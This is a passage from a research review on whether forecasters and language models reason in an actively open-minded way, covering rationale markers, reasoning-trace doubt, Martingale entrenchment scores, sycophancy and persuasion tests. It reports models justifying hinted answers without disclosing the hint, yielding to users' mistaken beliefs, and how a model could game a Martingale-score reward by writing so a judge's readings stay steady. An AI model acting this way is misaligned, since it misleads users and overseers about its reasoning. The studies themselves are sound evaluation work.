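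A developer can't simply use the open-minded marker alone, because the scores depend on the other markers in the prompt. When GPT-4o scored 500 rationales one marker at a time, only 59.6% of the scores matched the originals. On its own, the marker for a mismatch between forecast and rationale got the top score in 497 of the 500 rationales.

These correlations don't show that adding a marker to someone's reasoning would improve their forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues roughly tested this by comparing 214 forecasters whom the Project had randomly assigned to probability training against 199 it had not trained. The trained group scored higher on five markers, including statistical reasoning and use of facts. The open-minded marker was not among the five, although the course warned against confirmation bias. The trained group was no more accurate overall in this small sample, unlike in the Project's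 larger analyses. The test shows that training can change how people explain their forecasts without a measurable gain in accuracy, but it is too small to show that the markers make no difference.

### What human readers reward

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale, following a checklist from the training course. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 of these ratings, covering 5,190 rationales. The correlation between a rationale's average rating and the accuracy of its forecast was only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the composite of markers.

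The raters preferred longer explanations. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, which was almost unrelated to accuracy (−0.03). Facts were associated with accuracy, but the raters gave them more weight than the results justified. Extreme confidence was the strongest predictor of lower accuracy in the regression, but the raters hardly penalised it.

The comparison is a little unfair to the raters because they were given only the text, while GPT-4o was also given the probability. The raters therefore couldn't judge whether the two fit together, which is the marker with the largest positive weight. Human raters did better in the 2025 study, where they rated how helpful a rationale was. For single forecasts, their ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.19, slightly higher than the composite's 0.16. For forecasters, the correlation was 0.33, lower than the composite's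 0.46. Length was again the best single predictor of the ratings.

This preference for length is a bigger problem with AI advisors than with people. A volunteer who writes 300 words has at least spent some time on the question, but a language model can produce 300 words of considerations on both sides as easily as 30. Length is therefore a much weaker sign of how carefully the model examined the evidence.

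### Doubt and alternatives in models' reasoning traces

Developers have trained many recent models to reason at length before answering, and the resulting reasoning traces look open-minded, with many phrases like "wait", "alternatively" and "am I missing something?" In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested whether such behaviour correlates with correct answers. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models, eight with this training and seven without. The models were small (3 to 9 billion parameters) and answered questions, some with images, in mathematics, logic and academic subjects. GPT-4o marked nine behaviours as present or absent in each trace.

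For each behaviour, the researchers calculated what they call Behavioral Lift:

Lift = P(correct | behaviour present) − P(correct | behaviour absent)

For example, text-only models were right 51.4% of the time when the trace expressed doubt and 65.3% when it didn't, so the Lift of expressed doubt is −13.9 percentage points. The table shows four of the behaviours. The first two columns give how often each appeared on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and the third gives its Lift for text-only models on all their questions.

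| Behaviour | Long-reasoning models | Other models | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 |
| Testing alternative hypotheses | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 |
| Correcting an earlier step | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 |
| Matching confidence to the reasoning | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 |

Long-reasoning models expressed doubt about five times as often as the other models and tested alternatives about three times as often. Their traces were also longer, but most of the difference in frequency remained when Nyandwi and colleagues compared traces of similar length. They also compared two versions of OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Both versions started from the same base but were trained on different examples. The version trained to reason at length expressed doubt in 33.1% of its traces, and the other in 1.0%. However, traces that considered alternatives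 were hardly more likely to be right, and traces that expressed doubt were less likely to be right.

The main study used models far smaller than frontier models, but the pattern also appeared in seven frontier models' visible answers to 198 difficult science questions. In those answers, expressing doubt had a Lift of −23.2 points, and testing alternatives had a Lift of −2.5 points.

A negative Lift for doubt is not necessarily a fault, because a good advisor should express more doubt about the answers it is likely to get wrong. Lift counts any behaviour that accompanies wrong answers as a bad sign, so it is the wrong measure for doubt. The person taking the advice needs the doubt to show which answers to distrust.

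### Eight attempts at the same question

Hard questions produce both more doubt and more errors, which alone could explain the negative Lift. To remove the effect of difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues had small Qwen models from Alibaba answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. For each problem, they compared the attempts that showed a behaviour with those that didn't. The table gives the average difference in accuracy, in percentage points.

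| Behaviour | Long-reasoning model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt | +0.6 | −9.4 |
| Testing alternative hypotheses | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Correcting an earlier step | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Matching confidence to the reasoning | +30.5 | +51.8 |

The long-reasoning model's attempts were about as likely to be right whether or not they expressed doubt. Doubt may still have indicated that a problem was hard, but it didn't help distinguish good attempts at that problem from bad ones. Doubt was somewhat informative in the other model, which rarely expressed it. This difference is what one would expect if training had made doubt a habit of style in the long-reasoning model, since a phrase that appears in half of all traces is a weak warning.

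Testing alternatives had a small positive effect in the long-reasoning model, and correcting an earlier step had a large one. Correction is closer to what actively open-minded thinking requires, because the model has to find something wrong with its own work and revise it. Across the main data, correction mattered most in traces with at least one detected failure, where those that corrected a step reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often than those that didn't.

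Even these comparisons don't show that successful corrections improve an attempt, since an attempt may contain one because it was already going well. An experiment with prompts gives more direct evidence about doubt. When Nyandwi and colleagues instructed a Qwen model to express doubt at every step and add caveats even when fairly confident, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on another set of mathematics questions. A smaller drop on science questions could be due to chance. The instruction changed the traces in several ways at once, and it is a crude version of open-mindedness because it required hedging without asking the model to look for evidence. Still, the result shows that telling a model to add doubt to its traces can lower its accuracy.

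### A judge that knew the right answers

Matching confidence to the strength of the reasoning looks like the major exception, with a Lift of 79.6 points, but this result may be unsound. GPT-4o received the correct answer along with each trace, and the figures suggest that this influenced the label. A sound result would be important because this matching is part of the definition of AOT.

GPT-4o seems to have used the label "well calibrated" to mean something closer to "confident and correct". The text-only traces it marked as well calibrated were right 99.6% of the time, but a large set of calibrated traces should include many wrong answers unless nearly all the traces express near-certainty. About 31% of the wrong traces expressed doubt, which is the right response to shaky reasoning, yet GPT-4o marked only 0.6% of wrong traces as calibrated.

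Nyandwi and colleagues argue that the label tracks more than correctness, because it appeared in 95.9% of soundly reasoned traces but only 3.4% of those that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This shows that the label doesn't merely copy the answer key. But the same judge assigned the label and assessed the reasoning in a single reading, so a generally good or bad impression of a trace could produce the whole pattern. The comparison of repeated attempts has the same weakness.

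The finding about doubt is more reliable because a judge can spot "I'm not sure" without deciding whether the answer is right. Other language models also largely agreed with GPT-4o about when an explanation expressed doubt (a kappa of 0.71 to 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The kind of question also limits how far the results apply to advice. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, and a model that takes the right approach at once gains little from considering others. On one set of logic questions, the models without long reasoning scored higher than the models with it, 58.4% to 54.1%. Forecasters work with incomplete evidence from many sources, so they may gain more from looking for alternatives.

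*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to evaluating advice by scoring models' rationales for their forecasts. All the models received the same news and market prices for each event. A judge model then graded a sample of the rationales from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including how well they recognised uncertainty and synthesised the evidence. The Brier scores in the table come from 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sport.

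| Model | Brier score | Recognising uncertainty | Synthesising evidence | Average of five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 3.94 | 4.14 | 3.88 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 3.66 | 3.33 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 3.75 | 2.93 | 3.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 3.57 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 2.87 | 2.29 | 2.68 |

Of the five models, the most accurate forecaster also wrote the best rationales, and the least accurate wrote the worst. Among the other three, the grades for uncertainty run in nearly the opposite order to accuracy, but the differences are tiny and the margins of error on the Brier scores overlap. Newer models have since replaced all five. A more capable model will probably both forecast and write better, so comparing five models can't show whether recognising uncertainty improves a forecast. As with the tournament rationales, the grades are most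 useful for identifying the weakest work.

### What a text measure of AOT should count

Suppose someone asks two advisors whether a regulator will approve a new drug by the end of the year. The first gives an 80% chance and writes that the situation is complex, that regulators could always surprise us and that there are arguments on both sides. The second writes that it began at 80% because the drug's main trial succeeded, then looked for causes of delay and found that inspectors had cited the factory for contamination in March. Four of ten earlier applications with such a citation had missed their date, so it now gives 60%. The first advisor would score higher on a count of doubtful phrases, but the second shows more open-minded reasoning because it reports a search, a specific fact against its first view and a change of estimate that the fact can justify.

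A usable measure should therefore count specific evidence or alternatives that would make the favoured answer less likely, and ignore general admissions that it might be wrong. It should check that the evidence is real, since a model can invent it. It should also check whether the text fits the stated probability, because that fit had the largest positive weight in the tournament rationales. It should not reward a change of mind in itself, since a proper search may find nothing against the first view.

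Faults in an explanation deserve at least as much attention as virtues, because confirmation bias and simplification predicted accuracy better than the open-minded marker did. A judge can often see in a few lines that an explanation considers only one side. The measure also needs to penalize search that could not have changed the answer, since raters who favor longer explanations will not.

The judge should not know how the question turned out. Testers should compare explanations of similar length, preferably several attempts at the same question. They should score forecasts with the Brier score because, unlike a count of right answers, it rewards appropriate uncertainty.

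Even a measure built this way would only describe the text. Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that a written trace may be incomplete, may come after the fact or may not match the computation that produced the answer. A model could describe the contaminated factory in detail and still give the same estimate it would have given without that evidence. To find out whether the evidence changed the estimate, researchers have to record the model's estimate before and after presenting the evidence.

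## Whether models update on evidence or entrench their first opinion

It is hard to say how far new evidence should move a model's estimate on a single question, such as how much a contaminated factory should lower the chance of a drug's approval. Errors in updating are easier to detect across many questions, because probability theory rules out certain patterns in how a rational reasoner's beliefs change. One is belief entrenchment, in which reasoning tends to push a belief further in the direction it already leaned. Another is overreaction, in which each piece of evidence moves the belief too far.

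### Why a Bayesian cannot predict the next change

A Bayesian reasoner holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' theorem. Suppose it gives a drug a 60% chance of approval and expects an inspection report tomorrow. The report has an 80% chance of being favourable if the drug will be approved and a 30% chance if it won't, so the overall chance of a favourable report is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60%. A favourable report would raise the estimate of approval to 80% (0.48/0.60), and an unfavourable one would lower it to 30% (0.12/0.40). The expected change is zero, because a 60% chance of a 20-point rise balances a 40% chance of a 30-point fall. If the reasoner expected the report to raise its estimate on average, it would already have reason to raise it before seeing the report.

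Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If *b* is the present belief and Δ*b* is the next change, then for every starting belief *p*

E[Δ*b* | *b* = *p*] = 0

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a measurement. They record a model's belief before and after reasoning on many questions, then fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting belief:

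Δ*b* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*b* + error

The Martingale Score is the slope *β*₁, which equals the covariance of Δ*b* and *b* divided by the variance of *b*. The covariance is E[Δ*b* × *b*] − E[Δ*b*] × E[*b*]. A Bayesian's average change in belief, Δ*b*, is zero at every starting belief *b*, so both terms are zero, and so is the slope.

Suppose a model starts with beliefs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three questions, and its reasoning changes them by −0.03, 0 and +0.03. The starting beliefs differ from their mean of 0.5 by −0.3, 0 and +0.3. Multiplying each difference by the matching change and summing the results gives 0.018, and the squared differences sum to 0.18. The score is 0.018/0.18, or 0.1, so each belief moved away from 0.5 by a tenth of its starting distance.

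A positive score indicates entrenchment. Overreaction gives a negative score, because the most recent piece of evidence has pushed many of the highest estimates too high, and later evidence brings them back down.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a model reasons well. A model that ignores all evidence never changes its estimates, so it scores zero. A model that raises every estimate by five points also scores zero, because the intercept *β*₀ absorbs the shift. The score is useful because researchers can compute it without knowing the right answers, so they can use it on the contested questions where myside bias is worst in people.

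### Positive scores in 51 of 54 setups

He and colleagues tested six models that newer ones have since replaced: GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The models answered forecasting questions from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, assessed opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views, and judged whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o, acting as judge, read the text and assigned a probability after each step. Its probabilities correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who each rated about 20 problems.

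With three system prompts, there were 54 setups for step-by-step reasoning, and 51 had positive scores. The table gives the average score per step.

| Questions | Step by step | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Contested opinions | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.06 | 0.14 |

When reasoning step by step, every model scored higher on contested opinions than on forecasts under every prompt. Myside bias in people follows a similar pattern. All three negative scores came from the paper acceptance task, under a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief. He et al. report an average of 0.086 for that task, which is higher than the individual scores give unless the three negative ones are counted as positive.

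Even a score of 0.04 can matter because reasoning has many steps. If each step moved a belief 3.7% further from 50%, a forecast of 70% would reach 79% after ten steps without any new evidence.

Debate seems to help with forecasts, where none of its entrenchment scores differed significantly from zero. On papers, its entrenchment scores were higher than those of step-by-step reasoning, although He and colleagues conclude from a regression over all the data that debate reduces entrenchment.

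Setups with Martingale Scores further from zero, in either direction, also tended to have worse Brier scores. An advisor that always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. For step-by-step forecasts, a Martingale Score of zero went with a Brier score slightly below that, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with one above it. The association held in regressions that controlled for factors such as the model, the prompt and the kind of question. The evidence is less clear for paper acceptance, because a figure shows the same association but the paper's limitations section says the study did not demonstrate it.

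These forecasts contained little information, so moving them toward the extremes was likely to make them worse. Entrenchment might do less harm in a model with more informative forecasts.

### What a critical-thinking prompt changed

One of the three prompts began "Always consider the possibility that you may be wrong" and told the model to be very cautious about reinforcing its existing beliefs. The average score across the whole experiment was 0.072 with this prompt, 0.075 with no system prompt, and 0.082 with the prompt to defend the existing belief. The margins of error on these averages range from 0.014 to 0.018, so the 0.003 difference between this prompt and no system prompt could easily be chance.

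On forecasts the prompt lowered the score for three models and raised it for the other three.

| Model | No system prompt | Critical thinking | Defend existing belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.074 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.052 |

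The average fell from 0.031 to 0.018, but nearly all the fall came from Gemini. Without Gemini, the average fell from 0.022 to 0.021. On contested opinions, which had the highest step-by-step scores, the average fell only from 0.100 to 0.095.

A general reminder to doubt oneself did little in this experiment. He et al. suggest that training had already given the models most of what such a prompt can add, while a bad prompt can still do a lot of damage. But the models were still entrenched without a prompt, so there was room for improvement. The instruction may have changed how the reasoning sounded more than how the models weighed evidence.

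### Timid first answers and noisy readings

A positive score can also come from good reasoning that follows an underconfident first answer. For example, an advisor might say 60% for events that happen 80% of the time and 40% for events that happen 20% of the time. If reasoning moves these estimates to 80% and 20%, the Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16, but the Martingale Score is 2, which is very large. Reasoning that moves overconfident answers of 100% and 0% to 80% and 20% improves the Brier score by the same amount and gives a Martingale Score of −0.4. In both cases the score correctly shows that the advisor isn't a perfect Bayesian, but the reasoning is correcting an error in the first answer.

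Overly cautious first answers probably don't explain the main result. If they did, setups with higher scores should have had better Brier scores, but they had worse ones. Contested opinions have no outcomes to check against, though, so the higher scores there could partly reflect overly cautious first answers.

The way He and colleagues measured beliefs creates another problem. The judge's first probability comes before any reasoning, so it is GPT-4o's opinion of the question and may differ from the tested model's. The judge also receives the whole text before giving any probabilities. If the conclusion influences its reading of the starting belief, that belief will seem to predict the change, which raises the score. Agreement between judges can't rule this out, because they all followed the same procedure.

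Random errors in the readings have the opposite effect. Suppose a model stays at 60% and the judge misreads the first estimate as 65%. The data then show a high starting belief followed by a fall of five points. If the judge misreads it as 55%, they show a low starting belief followed by a rise. Either way, the model seems to overreact. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the size of this bias. With independent errors of variance *σ*² and true beliefs of variance *V*, a perfect Bayesian's expected score in a large sample is

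−*σ*² / (*V* + *σ*²)

If the standard deviation is 25 points for beliefs and 5 points for the errors, the score is −0.038. That is enough to cancel out the average entrenchment He and colleagues found on forecasts.

Akke and colleagues correct the bias by using the belief from one step earlier:

Corrected score = Cov(Δ*b*, earlier *b*) / Cov(*b*, earlier *b*)

The error in the earlier reading is independent of the errors in the two readings used to compute the change, so it does not bias the score. In a simulation, a perfect Bayesian with noisy readings scored −0.035 before the correction and 0.002 after it. The researchers credit the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 with spotting the bias while looking for bugs, although its own correction was incomplete.

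He and colleagues may have underestimated or overestimated entrenchment, and their published scores aren't enough to tell which. The true entrenchment was greater than they reported if the errors in their data were independent, but smaller if hindsight affected how the judge read the starting beliefs.

### Newer models with and without new data

DeepSeek R1 was clearly less entrenched than the other five models, and it was the only one that its developer had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. He and colleagues did not study such models systematically, but some later work suggests that they also tend to keep their first answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) had eight reasoning models solve mathematics problems and examined what the models wrote after reaching a first answer. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the answer, and mostly fewer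 than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections took up 17% to 48% of the text and added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. Many first answers were right, so confirming them isn't necessarily bias, but a long passage of checking is weak evidence that a model would have noticed a mistake.

Newer models seem to make the opposite error when new data arrive. Akke and colleagues gave five models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulated laboratory tasks, such as finding the best combination of ligand, solvent and temperature for a chemical reaction. In each of about ten rounds, the model chose a few experiments and received the results. A judge model used the reasoning trace to estimate the probability the tested model assigned to each ingredient being part of the best combination.

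Even after the correction, the scores were negative at every step. The researchers also used a measure that doesn't involve a slope, comparing the squared movement of beliefs with the reduction in uncertainty. For a Bayesian, the two are equal on average, but for these models the movement was larger. Beliefs changed about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones. The models overreacted even when the researchers replaced the chemicals with meaningless labels such as types of car, so the pattern doesn't depend on knowledge of chemistry.

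Akke and colleagues see no conflict with the earlier results, because He and colleagues studied models reasoning without a stream of new data. That is plausible, but the models changed as well as the task. Running the newer models on the original forecasting questions would help show which difference matters.

In a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave it advice supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy rate. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. But it also gave more weight to advice that contradicted it than a Bayesian would. An AI advisor may therefore be stubborn when rereading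 its own work and still give in too easily to a user who objects.

Even a model that updates correctly can also fail if it doesn't seek evidence against its current guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples. The models often proposed examples that fitted their current guess instead of ones that could refute it. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, but its ratio of refuting to confirming tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Similarly, the models in the laboratory tasks mentioned exploring in 92% of their traces, but stating a stronger intention to explore did not lead them to choose more novel experiments.

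### Updating on retrieved news

Forecasting advisors usually get new evidence from news searches. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a related news item. They compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model moved in the same direction as the crowd (up, down or no change) 26% of the time, and a version trained to reason did so 35% of the time. Giving that version all the earlier news as well lowered the figure to 32%.

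The researchers conclude that models respond too little to news, but their comparison with the crowd exaggerates the problem. The crowd's change covered everything that had happened since the question opened, while the model saw only one news item in the main test. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a change of two or three percentage points, but any movement by the crowd counted as a change. When the researchers asked only which way the news should move the forecast, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time.

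*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that giving models recent news articles improved some forecasts and worsened others. It attributes the worse forecasts to models anchoring on rumours, overweighting the latest events or losing track of how the question defined its terms.

Models can also count the same evidence more than once. In a study of question answering from retrieved documents, *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), paraphrases of one document were often about as persuasive as separate documents. An advisor with this weakness could become far too confident after reading ten rewrites of one news agency report. When the documents were evenly balanced, models also kept more of their original belief if the documents supporting it came first.

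A programmer can make a model's updating more explicit. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting agent that keeps a probability estimate and a structured summary of the evidence as it searches.

### Training on the score

He et al. propose using the Martingale Score as a training objective but leave this to future work. They suggest checking whether such training lowers both the Martingale Score and the Brier score, which no published result has yet shown.

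*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest experiment, which trained models to be consistent when there is no new evidence. Models answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their previous answers in view. These answers contain no new information about the question, so the average probability of each option should stay the same, which is called the martingale property. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Fine-tuning models with a penalty for drifting made their probabilities considerably more stable without reducing accuracy, which shows that training can bring a model closer to the martingale property. But an advisor also has to change its belief by the right amount when it gets new evidence, and this penalty does not train that.

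Such training also may not carry over to other kinds of reasoning. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a forum post from a research fellowship run by Anthropic, describes training models on one measure of truth-seeking and testing them on others. About half of these tests showed no improvement or a decline. The post includes the Martingale measure among its tests, but doesn't separately report the effect of training on it.

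The score would be a poor reward on its own. A model could bring it to zero by never changing its estimate, or by changing estimates at random. It could also learn to write so that the judge's readings stay steady, without changing its final answers. Adding the Brier score to the reward would penalise a model for ignoring useful evidence, at least on questions with known outcomes. This check isn't available for contested opinions, even though the models were more entrenched on those than on forecasts.

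## Arguments, assigned identities and user pressure

A model can become entrenched in its first opinion without any pressure from a user. In use, an advisor also deals with people who argue, reveal which answer they want, or object without giving a reason. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when a wish, an identity or an interest steers someone toward a conclusion. A language model has no party, reputation or savings to protect, but it can acquire a motive when a prompt assigns it an identity, a user reveals a preferred answer, or training rewards replies that people approve of.

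### Hints and training for approval

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested three small open models on the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a line saying that an expert favoured answer A. Models that switched to the hinted answer often justified it without mentioning the hint. The most effective hint was a fake earlier reply in which the model seemed to have already picked an option. Hints changed more answers on common-sense questions than on algebra, where a calculation can expose a wrong suggestion.

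The label "motivated" is a little harsh, because a model that is unsure of an answer has good reason to follow an expert. The explanation is still at fault, because its case for A seems to rest on the facts of the question, and a reader can't tell that the model would have chosen B without the hint.

Training is the usual explanation for sycophancy. Developers tune models on ratings of their replies, and earlier research found that people, and the models trained to predict people's ratings, prefer replies that affirm the user, so agreement is rewarded even when the user is wrong. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether sycophancy depends on having someone to please. They gave four frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, factual questions along with a user's mistaken belief. Some prompts said the user would see the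 answer and might respond, and others said only a private fact-checker would see it. The user's belief shifted the answers by a similar amount either way.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight, as they sometimes do with claims from other sources. Training could still be the cause, because a habit that models learned by pleasing raters could persist when there is nobody to please. But their conclusion suggests that telling a model its user won't mind being contradicted would have little effect.

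### Models with an assigned party or profession

Without an assigned identity, models show little of the motivated reasoning that psychologists find in people. In one experiment, people read about a 2007 US energy law, and those who expected to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from this study and three similar ones. If models reasoned as the participants did, their opinions would rise and fall across the experimental conditions in the same way. Of the 22 correlations the researchers could calculate, only three were significant, and none was strong. Models often declined to give an opinion, which left gaps in the data. The result also doesn't show that the models were unbiased, since things that don't sway people might sway a model.

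Results differ when models are assigned a political party. In *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025) told agents based on three models, all now old, to assume they were Democrats or Republicans. Each agent then learned about four sources, which differed in their politics and in how well they did on a meaningless sentence-sorting task. Before giving its final answer on that task, the agent could choose one of two sources and see its answer. The table shows how often agents picked a like-minded source that was right half the time over a political opponent that was right 80% of the time.

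| Model | No intervention | Reminder about accuracy | "Global political citizen" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8% | 66.5% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.6% | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 82.8% | 64.5% | 95.3% |

The accuracy reminder helped Qwen a lot, GPT-3.5 a little and Llama hardly at all. Results for the citizen prompt suggest that a debiasing prompt can work on one task and increase bias on another. The prompt described someone who empathises with people of other political affiliations, but it made two of the three models more partisan in their choice of source. It worked better when four agents of the same party discussed whether news claims were true. All-Democrat groups of Llama agents ended up right 58% of the time with the prompt and 44% without it, where guessing would give 50%.

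People in the human study that Borah and colleagues copied also preferred like-minded sources, so a model that does the same when told to be a partisan may just be portraying one accurately. The experiment doesn't show that the model would choose sources this way as an ordinary advisor. The risk is greater for companies that give their advisors a character, because the character may affect more than the advisor's tone. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), an early ChatGPT model scored 33% lower on reasoning tests when told to be a physically disabled person than when told to be an able-bodied one, although the persona was irrelevant to the questions.

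Professional roles are a harder case, since a lawyer is supposed to take sides. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 summarise 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court rulings in the role of a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one side, or with no role. Three people with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases. In the criminal cases, they judged all of o1's defence-lawyer summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than a fifth of its prosecutor summaries. But the prompt for the defence-lawyer role told the model to support the client, so this result is partly due to the model following instructions.

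An automated count of the facts in each summary found much less slant. Defence summaries included favourable facts at a rate only 1 to 4 percentage points higher than unfavourable ones, and summaries with no assigned role had a gap of about 5 points in the same direction. Cho and colleagues conclude that models favour their role even when told to be balanced, but their figures only weakly support this. Summaries from the prosecutor's prompt, which required attention to evidence on both sides, had a gap of 0 to 2 points.

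### What a count of changed minds rewards

Two studies have tried to measure open-mindedness in models, both by counting how often arguments change a model's position. In *MILLSTONE* (September 2025), Triedman and Shmatikov took 107 contested issues from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website, ranging from gun control to whether the US should keep the penny. They first asked each model for its position without any arguments, then supplied arguments for one side only, three times as many for one side as for the other, or equal numbers for both. They tested five models on all the issues and four more on the ten that had most divided the first five.

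The score for an issue counts only the sets of arguments that flip the model's most common answer:

Score = (100/9) × Σ weight × |change in the share of "pro" answers|

The weight is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for a three-to-one majority and 3 for an even balance. If a model's "pro" share falls from 67% to 14% after it reads mostly "con" arguments, that set adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 to the sum.

A model that always answers "pro" at first and then always follows the majority of the arguments scores 3/9, or 33. It flips when most of the arguments are "con" (2 points) and when all of them are (1 point). To score 100, it would also have to switch to "con" after reading balanced arguments, and even after reading only "pro" arguments. Flips after balanced arguments, which give the least reason to change sides, carry the most weight.

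Actual scores were low, ranging from 5.2 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.1 for Claude Opus 4 on the full set. On the ten most divisive issues, Grok 3 scored highest, at 10.6. Opus 4 often refused to take a position when given no arguments (83% of the time on gun control), but stopped refusing once it was given some. Refusals count as a third kind of answer, so this change may have raised its score.

Some of the changes look more like instability than open-mindedness. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health-insurance law of 2010, it opposed the law every time. After the researchers added a single argument in favour, it opposed the law 6.7% of the time. One argument could justify this change if it were much better than the others, but the score doesn't measure the quality of the arguments. Triedman and Shmatikov themselves write that the score "measures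 susceptibility to opinion manipulation".

In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (December 2025), Bilgin, Sami and colleagues tested what happens when a prompt asks an AI agent to be open-minded. They gave each agent a "belief box" stating a belief and its strength from 1 to 5, and told the agent how open-minded to be, also from 1 to 5. The agents then read an argument against their belief about one of 46 ethical cases, such as whether an insurance agent had acted in bad faith. People had previously argued over these cases in a game with a judge, and the researchers called the winning side's view "aligned".

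Agents with higher openness settings changed their beliefs more often. They moved more toward the aligned view when they started from the other one, and also more away from it when they started there. The equation in the agents' instructions makes this unsurprising:

New strength = old strength + openness × force of the argument

Openness makes every argument more persuasive, good or bad. AOT instead means judging correctly how strong each argument is.

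Bilgin and colleagues also set every agent's openness to the maximum and had one agent with the right answer to an exam question debate one or more agents with a wrong answer. Against a single opponent, Llama 3.3 gave up the right answer 18.4% of the time, Phi-4 18.0% and GPT-4o mini 3.2%. Against three opponents, all three models gave it up less often. On the ethical cases, only Phi-4 clearly gave in more often to larger groups of opponents. Bilgin and colleagues nevertheless count their hypothesis about peer pressure as supported.

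### A two-by-two test

A good updater changes its mind in response to strong arguments but not weak ones. *SWAY* (2026) similarly distinguishes updating on evidence or a compelling argument from yielding to a user who merely sounds certain.

A test of this needs both strong and weak arguments, on questions the model first got right and on questions it first got wrong. The table uses invented numbers to show how often three imaginary advisors change their answer in each of these four situations.

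| Invented advisor | Weak argument, model right | Weak argument, model wrong | Strong argument, model right | Strong argument, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Yielding | 80% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Discriminating | 5% | 15% | 60% | 85% |

Open-mindedness is better measured by how much more often an advisor changes its answer for strong arguments than for weak ones. This difference is 5 percentage points for both the stubborn and yielding advisors and 62.5 for the discriminating one. A simple count of changes would rank the yielding advisor as the most open-minded, because it changes its answer 82.5% of the time on average. Most tests of sycophancy use only weak arguments against right answers, so they can't distinguish the stubborn advisor from the discriminating one.

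The discriminating advisor sometimes gives up a correct answer in response to a strong argument, as it should. Similarly, a reader with no other evidence has good reason to believe a misprint in a normally reliable reference book. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. The advisor also corrects a few errors after weak objections, because rechecking an answer can reveal a mistake that wasn't mentioned in the objection.

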